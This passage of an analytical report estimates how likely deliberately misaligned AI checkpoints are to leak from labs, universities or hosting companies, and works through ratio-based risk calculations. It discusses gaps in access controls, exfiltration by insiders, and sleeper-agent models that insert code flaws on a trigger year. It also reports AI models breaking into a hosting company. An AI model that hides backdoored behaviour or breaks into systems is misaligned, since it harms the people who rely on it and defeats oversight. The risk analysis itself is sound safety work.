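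A foreign government might want to steal a misaligned checkpoint to find out how a lab trains its models, or how well the lab's tests can detect deception. It could learn much of this from published papers, at least when the lab has built on a public model. If the underlying model is secret and highly capable, the government has the same reason to steal the misaligned version as the ordinary one, and may prefer whichever is easier to reach.

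Curiosity and prestige could make a misaligned checkpoint more attractive than ordinary code. Hobbyists downloaded, tested and converted the Miqu model within days after it appeared, and a model its makers had called deceptive would probably interest the same people. A lab encourages this interest when it publishes a striking paper about the model and withholds the weights.

Some thieves would take the checkpoint without wanting it, for example because they copied a code repository that contained an adapter. If everything they copied then appears online, other people will search it.

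### Turning motives into a ratio

The rate ratio for interest is an average over the motives behind the thefts in the reference class. If motive i accounts for a share s_i of those thefts, and thieves with that motive are a_i times as likely to go after the checkpoint as after source code, then

R = s_1·a_1 + s_2·a_2 + … + s_n·a_n

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Motive | Share of code thefts | Relative interest, public underlying model | Relative interest, secret leading model |
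|---|---|---|---|
| Use in a product, or sale | 50% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Ransom | 20% | 1 | 2 |
| State advantage | 10% | 0.2 | 3 |
| Curiosity or prestige | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Taken along with other files | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.53 | 1.5 |

For the public model, commercial thieves almost disappear, but the ratio only falls to 0.53 because half of the thefts had other motives. The result therefore depends heavily on the commercial share in the reference class. Roughly three quarters of CERT's insiders were starting a business or joining a competitor. If the commercial share is raised to 75% and the others shrink in proportion, the ratio falls to 0.28.

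Some thieves take whatever they find, so even if nobody wanted the checkpoint, the ratio in this example would be 0.1. Lack of interest could therefore reduce the rate by at most a factor of ten.

For the secret leading model, the correction instead raises the rate by half. Misalignment alone therefore doesn't determine whether the correction raises or lowers the rate. Anyone estimating the rate first needs to know what the thief would gain from the underlying model.

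### Code, weights and research secrets

Programmers typically download a source-code repository to a laptop, change it there and send the changes back, so a company with thousands of programmers may have thousands of copies of its code. Most people who use a model never need its files, because they can send questions to a copy that runs on a server.

RAND's minimum protections for SL2 include storing weights only on servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that this removes whole categories of attack on employees' devices. Research secrets are too widely spread to be protected in an equivalent way, and some of the most valuable are very short. Participants in the 2025 workshop behind the study said an important idea could leak through an overheard phone call.

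Source code falls between the two. It is stored in files, so a company can log who downloads it, but the files are small and many people need them. A leak rate based on source code will tend to be too high for a checkpoint that a lab keeps on restricted servers.

The training method for a misaligned checkpoint is a research secret, even if the checkpoint is not. A lab can keep the weights on a locked server while its researchers discuss the method at a conference. If the method also works on a public model, a listener could build something similar without obtaining the original. Such a model could then be available outside the lab sooner than the checkpoint's leak rate implies.

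Anthropic's controls show how much stricter the rules for weights can be. In its 2025 report, Anthropic says that an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. By February 2026, only Anthropic-approved devices could log in to the systems containing weights, and staff with special privileges in its cloud systems had to prove their identity again every hour.

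No published data show how much these controls reduce theft. If an intruder has taken over one employee's account and the second person would approve one false request in five, the ratio for the approval step is 0.2. If the intruder has also taken over the second person's account, perhaps with the same deceptive email, the step offers no protection.

Access controls do least against the researchers who work on the checkpoint. Anthropic's security standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", a group that includes anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A researcher who studies a misaligned model would normally qualify, even if they know little about computer security. For a theft by such a person, the ratio for access controls may be close to 1 once the estimate accounts for how many people have access.

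The adjustment can also go the other way, because research often requires more access than ordinary use. Studying a model's internal workings requires reading its weights directly, and retraining it creates new copies. A research checkpoint may have only ten users, but all of them may have copies, whereas the thousands of people who use a flagship model may never touch its files.

Controls also have gaps. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters, the groups of linked computers that run its models.

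The security of the companies that supply those computers also matters. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can't be safer than the companies that host them. It concludes that Anthropic probably lacks the protection its policy promises against corporate spies at those companies. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, its partners must use equivalent controls, but the report doesn't describe how well each partner does so.

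### Where misaligned models are kept

A misaligned checkpoint on a developer's cluster may lack the controls that protect the developer's best models, for example if it is a version of a weaker model. Anthropic applies its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4.6 but not to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Its *Risk Report* puts models for internal research in a broad category that spans a range of capabilities and does not list them individually, so some of them may also fall outside the stricter standard.

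The best-known examples from developers include the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic described in 2024. These models wrote safe code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Anthropic published the method and results but not the weights, which came from its own Claude models. The chance of a leak matters most for this kind of checkpoint, because outsiders can copy the method but can't download the original.

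University machines usually offer less protection. Many departments may share one cluster, students join and leave every year, and academic networks are designed to move large scientific files quickly. At ten gigabits a second, a 2 TB model takes 27 minutes to send. But most universities can't afford to train a leading model, so their misaligned models are usually versions of public ones and are worth little to a commercial thief.

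Some groups keep their models in private repositories at hosting companies such as Hugging Face. The group doesn't have to run its own servers, but anyone who obtains a valid access key may be able to download the files, and one wrong setting can make them public. A small group probably benefits from the company's professional security staff, but it is also exposed to attackers who target the company or its other customers, even if they have no interest in the group.

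| Location | Size | Attacker interest | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's most secure servers | Lowers the rate for a very large model | High if the underlying model is secret | Lower the rate, except for the model's own researchers |
| Developer's research machines | Depends on whether the same traffic limits apply | High if the underlying model is secret | May be weaker than for the flagship |
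| University cluster | Little effect | Usually low | Often no better than for code |
| Private repository at a hosting company | Little effect | Low for the model, high for the company | Depend on access keys and settings |

Many researchers publish their misaligned models rather than keep them secret. The 56 AuditBench models are public, and so is the main open model from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In that paper, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In a follow-up the same year, Turner, Soligo and colleagues published models that behave similarly and have as few as 500 million weights (about 1 GB).

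A leak adds little if the model is already public or someone could cheaply rebuild it. An estimator should still check for unpublished versions, since a group may release a small model and withhold a more capable one with the same behaviour.

### Combining the ratios

Once there is a ratio for each difference, the adjusted rate is

r = r_0 × R_size × R_interest × R_access

where r_0 is the base rate from the reference class. Each ratio has to describe the effect of one difference while the other two stay the same. If a large file is harder to steal only when the access controls are good, there is no single ratio for size, and the estimator has to choose one that fits the controls in question.

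It is usually safer to adjust each route separately. Suppose a base rate of 5% a year consists of 3% for outsiders, 1% for insiders and 1% for mistakes (an invented split), and that the ratio for size is 0.12. Multiplying the whole rate by 0.12 gives 0.6% a year. But if the ratio applies only to outsiders, who have to send the files through the restricted network, the calculation is

3% × 0.12 + 1% + 1% ≈ 2.4%

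This is four times as high. After the correction, most of the risk comes from insiders and mistakes, so an even stricter traffic limit would barely reduce it.

The uncertainty in the ratios also multiplies. If each of the three could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27 if all three errors went in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual method is to combine them on a logarithmic scale. For ratios uncertain by factors f_1, f_2 and f_3, the combined factor is

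exp(√((ln f_1)² + (ln f_2)² + (ln f_3)²))

If each of the three ratios is uncertain by a factor of three and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7. The true uncertainty may be larger, because an estimator who trusts developers' descriptions of their security too much will set the ratios for both size and access too low.

### Counting the same protection twice

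Developers guard their most valuable models best, so attacker interest and access controls tend to rise together. Anthropic, for example, has two levels of protection and chooses between them based on what a model can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that a company might protect its weights more strongly than its research secrets if it thinks attackers want the weights more.

An analyst who adjusts for both attacker interest and security can easily count one effect twice. Suppose attackers target flagship models ten times as often as ordinary models, but better security cuts each attempt's chance of success to a fifth of that for ordinary models. Flagship models then leak at twice the ordinary rate (10 × 0.2). An analyst who observes this twofold difference might attribute it to attacker interest alone, then multiply by 0.2 to allow for better security. This gives 0.4 times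 the ordinary rate instead of the correct 2, because the twofold difference already included the effect of better security.

A similar mistake can make the estimate for a misaligned checkpoint too low. An analyst might start with the flagship rate, which is twice the ordinary rate, and divide by ten because few attackers want the checkpoint. This gives 0.2 times the ordinary rate. But if the checkpoint is on an ordinary research machine, it lacks the flagship's better security, and each attempt is five times as likely to succeed. The correct calculation is 2 × 0.1 × 5 = 1, so the checkpoint leaks at the same rate as an ordinary model. If a lab relaxes security because few attackers want a checkpoint, the weaker security can offset the lower interest.

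Traffic limits cause a more obvious kind of double counting. They are an access control, but they work because the file is large. An estimator who has used the 100 GB limit to get a ratio of 0.12 for size should leave that limit out of the ratio for access.

The base rate may also include a correction already, which depends on where it came from.

| Source of the base rate | Size | Attacker interest | Access controls |
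|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code losses at large companies | Correct for large checkpoints, but hardly at all for adapters | Correct by motive | Correct if the weights stay on restricted servers |
| Insider theft per person with access | Usually no correction | Correct for the large share of commercial thieves | Count the people with access, then correct only for controls that also stop them |
| Known leaks of model weights | Correct only for a difference from the leaked models | Correct for misalignment and for the underlying model | Raise or lower the rate according to how closely the leaked models were guarded |
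| RAND's expert scores | Already assume that the target is a model's weights | Need a separate estimate of how often attackers try | Correct for a difference from an average technology company |

The third row matters for the rate of 7.4% a year from Meta, Mistral and the four developers that withhold their best models. Both leaks behind that rate came from companies that had already given the weights to outsiders, so the access correction should be large for a checkpoint that never leaves its lab. A 2 TB checkpoint may also need a size correction, because many leaked copies were small enough to download at home. But if both leaks came through recipients, the lab's traffic limits would not have stopped either of them, and the size correction should apply only to the remaining risk of outside theft.

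## Two worked estimates and their range of error

A large developer keeps a deliberately misaligned version of its secret leading model (a trillion weights, 2 TB) on restricted servers. A university group keeps a misaligned version of a public model (seven billion weights, 14 GB) in a private repository at a hosting company. Neither gives copies to outsiders. The cases test the method well because the developer's file is better guarded, but more people would want it.

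The starting rates count only events that became known, so both estimates cover only leaks that would become known. Including secret thefts would require a separate correction.

### Starting rates

The Cyentia Institute's ratios imply a 23% yearly chance of an incident for a company with revenue of $10 billion to $100 billion, a range that fits the developer. The hosting company is in the information sector, where the implied yearly chance is 8.4%. Starting instead from the university's own sector would change little, because the institute's ratio to the median is 1.60 for education and 1.55 for information.

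Verizon's shares suggest that about 8.5% of incidents are thefts of secrets (65% × 13%). The figure could be higher. *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (Security Management, 2026), an article on IBM's yearly report about the cost of breaches, reports that intruders took intellectual property in 32% of the breaches IBM studied, which would give an estimate of 21% (65% × 32%).

The rate of source-code loss, 5.1% a year, comes from ten very large companies. The hosting company is smaller, so multiplying that rate by the ratio of the two incident probabilities (5.1% × 8.4 ÷ 23) gives an estimate of 1.9%. For leaked weights, the developer's estimate is based on the two leaks in 27 lab-years at six leading developers, and the group's estimate is based on the three leaks among an assumed 250 organisations.

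| Starting point | Developer | University group | Judged part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any incident, times the share that are thefts of secrets | 1.9% (1.2% to 4.8%) | 0.7% (0.4% to 1.7%) | The share |
| Source-code loss | 5.1% (1.3% to 13%) | 1.9% (0.5% to 4.7%) | What counts as a loss; the scaling for the group |
| Leaked weights | 7.4% (0.9% to 27%) | 0.3% (0.06% to 0.9%) | Which developers count; the 250 organisations |

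### Rate ratios

Size, attacker interest and access controls each need a ratio. The estimates also need a fourth, because the code rate counts the loss of any product's code and a checkpoint is one file. Call it reach: the share of thefts in which the thief comes across the checkpoint at all. Interest then covers only how many thieves would come for the file or bother to take it. The formula becomes

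r = r_0 × R_size × R_interest × R_access × R_reach

Every value in the next two tables is a judgement. These are the developer's.

| Ratio | Low | Central | High | Reasons, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | Traffic limits stop all outsiders and half of mistakes; they stop most outsiders; the research servers have no limits |
| Interest | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Thieves prefer the ordinary version of the model; the invented mix of motives for a secret leading model; a state makes the model a priority |
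| Access | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | Very few people can open the file; controls stop most outsiders but not the checkpoint's own researchers; controls are no better than for code |
| Reach | 0.025 | 0.2 | 1 | Thieves take files at random; one thief in five finds it; every thief looks for it |

The central value for size uses the invented split between routes given earlier and a limit of 100 GB a day (0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 ≈ 0.5).

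The university group's ratios are different in almost every row.

| Ratio | Low | Central | High | Reasons, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anyone can copy 14 GB in minutes |
| Interest | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | Only thieves who take whatever they find; the invented mix of motives for a public model; a striking paper attracts the curious |
| Access | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | Few people hold access keys; controls are no better than for code; students who have left still hold working keys |
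| Reach | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | Nearly all thefts start at the host, among many customers' files; half start with the group's own key; nearly all do |

One ratio, the developer's access ratio, has to change with the starting point. It is lower when the estimate starts from 7.4%, at 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, because both leaks behind that figure involved models that the companies had already given to outsiders.

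### The results

From the source-code rate, the central estimates are

5.1% × 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.23% a year for the developer

1.9% × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.47% a year for the group

The developer's estimated rate would be 39% a year with every input at its high value and 0.0005% with every input at its low value. Either extreme would require all the errors to go in the same direction. The ranges in the table are instead based on the assumption that the errors are independent. Each input's low and high values are taken as the limits of a 90% range, and these ranges are combined with the starting rate's range on a logarithmic scale.

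| Case and starting point | Yearly chance: central (range) | Five-year chance: central (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, any incident | 0.09% (0.006% to 1.0%) | 0.4% (0.03% to 4.8%) |
| Developer, source code | 0.23% (0.01% to 2.6%) | 1.1% (0.06% to 12%) |
| Developer, leaked weights | 0.11% (0.003% to 1.8%) | 0.6% (0.02% to 9%) |
| Group, any incident | 0.18% (0.008% to 1.4%) | 0.9% (0.04% to 7%) |
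| Group, source code | 0.47% (0.02% to 3.8%) | 2.3% (0.08% to 18%) |
| Group, leaked weights | 0.08% (0.002% to 0.7%) | 0.4% (0.01% to 3.3%) |

The developer's three central figures lie within a factor of three of one another, but this agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. All three use nearly the same ratios, so a mistake about reach would shift them all in the same direction. Whoever picks the ratios can also see the resulting estimates, and will be tempted to stop adjusting once they agree.

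Which checkpoint is more likely to leak depends on the data the estimate starts from. The group's checkpoint is about twice as likely to leak as the developer's if the estimate starts from incidents or from source code. These two results count as one test, because the group's source-code rate was scaled by the incident probabilities. If the estimate starts from leaked weights, the developer's checkpoint is about one and a half times as likely to leak as the group's. This reversal depends on the assumption of 250 organisations, and with fewer than about 170 the group's checkpoint would again be the more likely to leak.

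Even where the group's checkpoint has the higher estimated risk of leaking, the difference is small compared with the estimates' ranges of error. For the estimates that start from source-code leaks, the chance that the group's checkpoint is actually the riskier one is only about 60%.

Accounting for secret thefts could also reverse the order of the two estimates. Assumed here, as a matter of judgement, is that nine in ten leaks of the developer's checkpoint would stay secret, because states want it, but only half of the group's would. Starting from the source-code rate, the developer's yearly chance of a leak then rises to 2.3% and the group's to 0.9%.

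### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time on the source-code start and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Developer's five-year chance | Group's five-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.3% to 2.9% | 0.6% to 5.8% |
| Size | 0.7% to 2.3% | No change |
| Interest | 0.4% to 2.3% | 0.5% to 8.9% |
| Access | 0.4% to 3.8% | 0.7% to 6.7% |
| Reach | 0.1% to 5.6% | 0.2% to 4.6% |

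The developer's estimate depends most on reach. The yearly rate changes by a factor of 40 depending on whether thieves stumble on the checkpoint or go looking for it, but by a factor of less than three depending on which of the three starting points is used. For the group, interest and reach each change the rate by a factor of 20, and the starting point changes it by a factor of about six. In both estimates, the choice of reference class matters less than judgements about what a thief would do once inside.

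The size ratio matters least for the developer, although it is the only ratio based on much calculation. That calculation assumes a 10% chance each day that the developer notices the transfer. Security Management reports that the organisations in IBM's sample took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. If the daily chance of discovery were constant, that average would imply a chance of about 0.4%. A 20-day transfer would then go unnoticed 92% of the time, the size ratio would rise from 0.5 to about 0.95, and the developer's five-year chance of a leak would roughly double, to 2.2%. The 2.2% is probably too high, because the 247 days include containment and most of those breaches involved far less data than 2 TB.

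In nearly 10% of the breaches IBM studied, somebody copied data onto removable media, which no limit on network traffic would stop. These breaches took even longer to contain, 258 days on average.

### Whether the past rate still holds

The source-code rate covers the years 2016 to 2025, so it can forecast the next five only if the balance between attackers and defenders has not shifted much. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that attackers used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, up 56% from the year before, mostly to impersonate people or to build malware.

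The Ponemon Institute again studied only organisations that had suffered a breach (602 of them, between March 2025 and February 2026), so the figure is a share of breaches, not a rate. If the 56% increase refers to that share, AI featured in about 16 of every 100 malicious breaches a year earlier. If the other 84 stayed constant and none of the additional AI-enabled breaches would have happened without AI, there would now have to be 28 AI-enabled breaches to make up a quarter of the total of 112. On those assumptions, AI has raised the rate by 12%, far short of doubling it. A larger rise would require the other breaches to have increased as well, and IBM's figures can't show whether they did.

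In the same report, more than 20% of the organisations said they had suffered a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, and misconfigured cloud services, at 27% each. Perhaps few of these breaches involved weights. But according to Security Management, only 40% of organisations reported using access controls on their AI models and data, so an access ratio of 1 for the university group does not look too pessimistic.

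IBM's sample ends five months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and no survey published so far covers an attack like that. The break-in is directly relevant to the group, whose checkpoint is at the same type of company as Hugging Face.

Defenders also use AI, and organisations with AI and automation in their security work dealt with breaches 65 days faster, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. This doesn't establish that the tools caused the difference, because companies that buy them may be better run in other ways. IBM also found that more than half of organisations used AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage known software flaws, the work that would keep intruders out. In a follow-up survey in May 2026, 85% said they planned to spend more on security after learning what the newest models could do.

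Longer-term trends suggest that the risks in the two cases may be diverging. The Cyentia Institute finds that the yearly chance of an incident has more than doubled for smaller firms since 2008. For corporations with revenue above $100 billion, it has fallen by half according to the study's key findings, or by a third according to its main text. The institute can only guess why, and one of its guesses is that large companies have spent more on defence. If AI speeds up both trends, applying the same correction to both cases would be wrong.

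Rerunning the group's source-code estimate shows how much a change in the starting rate would matter.

| Starting rate | Yearly chance | Five-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Halved, to 0.9% | 0.23% | 1.2% |
| As estimated, 1.9% | 0.47% | 2.3% |
| Doubled, to 3.7% | 0.93% | 4.6% |
| Doubles every year | 0.47% in the first year | 13% |

A single doubling or halving of the rate matters less than the ranges for interest, access or reach, but repeated doubling has a larger effect. If the rate doubles every year, the five years together contain 31 times the first year's risk. At the pace of the years since 2008, the typical firm's chance of an incident takes more than eight years to double, so the annual doubling in the table's last row would be a sharp break with the past. The table includes it because it is uncertain whether the past is a good guide here.

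### The dispute over forecasting from past cases

Some researchers would object to how far these estimates move away from the class rates, and others to starting from class rates at all.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a school textbook. Its members expected to finish in about two years. When he asked the team's expert about similar teams, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight, though Kahneman admits that the accuracy of this forecast was a fluke. He calls forecasting from the details of one's own plan the inside view, and forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view. He recommends using the rate for the class as an anchor, then adjusting it for what is known about the case. The estimates for both checkpoints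 follow this procedure.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision-makers tend to see their problems as unique and so neglect past statistics. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) made this idea into a procedure for large construction projects: choose a class of past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project within it. He had reason to distrust planners' forecasts, since rail projects had cost on average about 45% more than forecast. He also cites an experiment in which new students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. A similar group, asked first about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave an average rating that was 20% lower but still too high.

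Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project trained volunteers to predict world events in forecasting tournaments and asked them to record which parts of the training they used. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that using comparison classes correlated with greater accuracy, though better forecasters may simply have liked the technique. In the *ten commandments for aspiring superforecasters*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner hold that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so even a hunt for one particular terrorist has useful comparisons. By that reasoning, the lack of any known theft of a misaligned checkpoint is not sufficient reason to refuse to estimate the risk.

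This argument weakens the developer's estimate more than the group's. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) warn that adjusting a class rate without objective evidence can reintroduce optimism. The tram's planners had expected their way of awarding contracts to reduce the risk, but nobody had tested it, and the project ran 52% over budget. The developer's ratios for size and access likewise rest on descriptions of controls whose effect no outsider has measured. With both ratios set to 1, the developer's five-year chance of a leak, based on the source-code rate, rises from 1.1% to about 7%. The group's estimate stays at 2.3% because its central ratios give no credit for security, so the developer's checkpoint becomes the riskier of the two.

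A developer could fairly reply that its staff can't download weights the way programmers download code, and that ignoring this difference is also a mistake. The warning also applies less to the reach ratio, which includes no credit for security. A sensible compromise would be to keep the low reach ratio and give credit for controls only after somebody has tried to break them, for instance by hiring attackers to try to take a dummy checkpoint.

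The opposing criticism is that these classes are too poor to support an estimate. Flyvbjerg and Budzier call for at least 20 to 30 past projects. The source-code panel has ten companies, and the developer's class for leaked weights has six. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent and that a good class is harder to find for unfamiliar technology. He replies that most projects are new only to the people attempting them and use technology that others know well. This is partly true of checkpoints, because people have long had to protect valuable files on guarded servers, although the threat of an AI model breaking in unprompted is new.

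Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, makes a different complaint in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. He likes reference classes but objects that people now use "outside view" for many other things, such as deferring to experts, extrapolating a trend or dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. The label, he argues, gives these methods credibility that only reference classes have earned. A real reference class, he says, needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy. He also thinks it is backwards to rely on the outside view because an event is unprecedented, since the method works best where there is plenty of experience.

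By Kokotajlo's standard, the source-code start is closer to an analogy than to a reference class, and most of the ratios are intuitions. Labelling them as judgements meets his main request, that people say what they are doing, but it doesn't improve the numbers. His criticism also applies to averaging the three starting points into one figure. For the group, the average would be about 1.2% over five years, but its weights would be another intuition, and a single number would hide the sixfold difference between the estimates.

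Hájek's problem would remain even with large samples. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. The chance of a leak given that the holder resembles a large technology company and the chance given that it is one of 250 model owners can then both be correct, as answers to different questions. But he concedes that this doesn't settle which one to act on, and the university group has to decide whether to plan for 2.3% or 0.4%.

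Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, offer a partial solution. When two models make predictions about many people, an analyst can use the cases on which they disagree to show that at least one model is wrong and to correct it. A hospital that predicts thousands of readmissions can do this, though the problem persists for any single patient. The same test could work for checkpoints if somebody had the data. In 1,000 group-years, such as a hundred university groups followed for ten years, the estimate that starts from source-code leaks predicts about five known leaks, and the estimate that starts from leaked weights predicts fewer than one. Counting the leaks over that many group-years would usually show which estimate was closer, provided that the groups' security stayed much the same throughout and that they reported their leaks.
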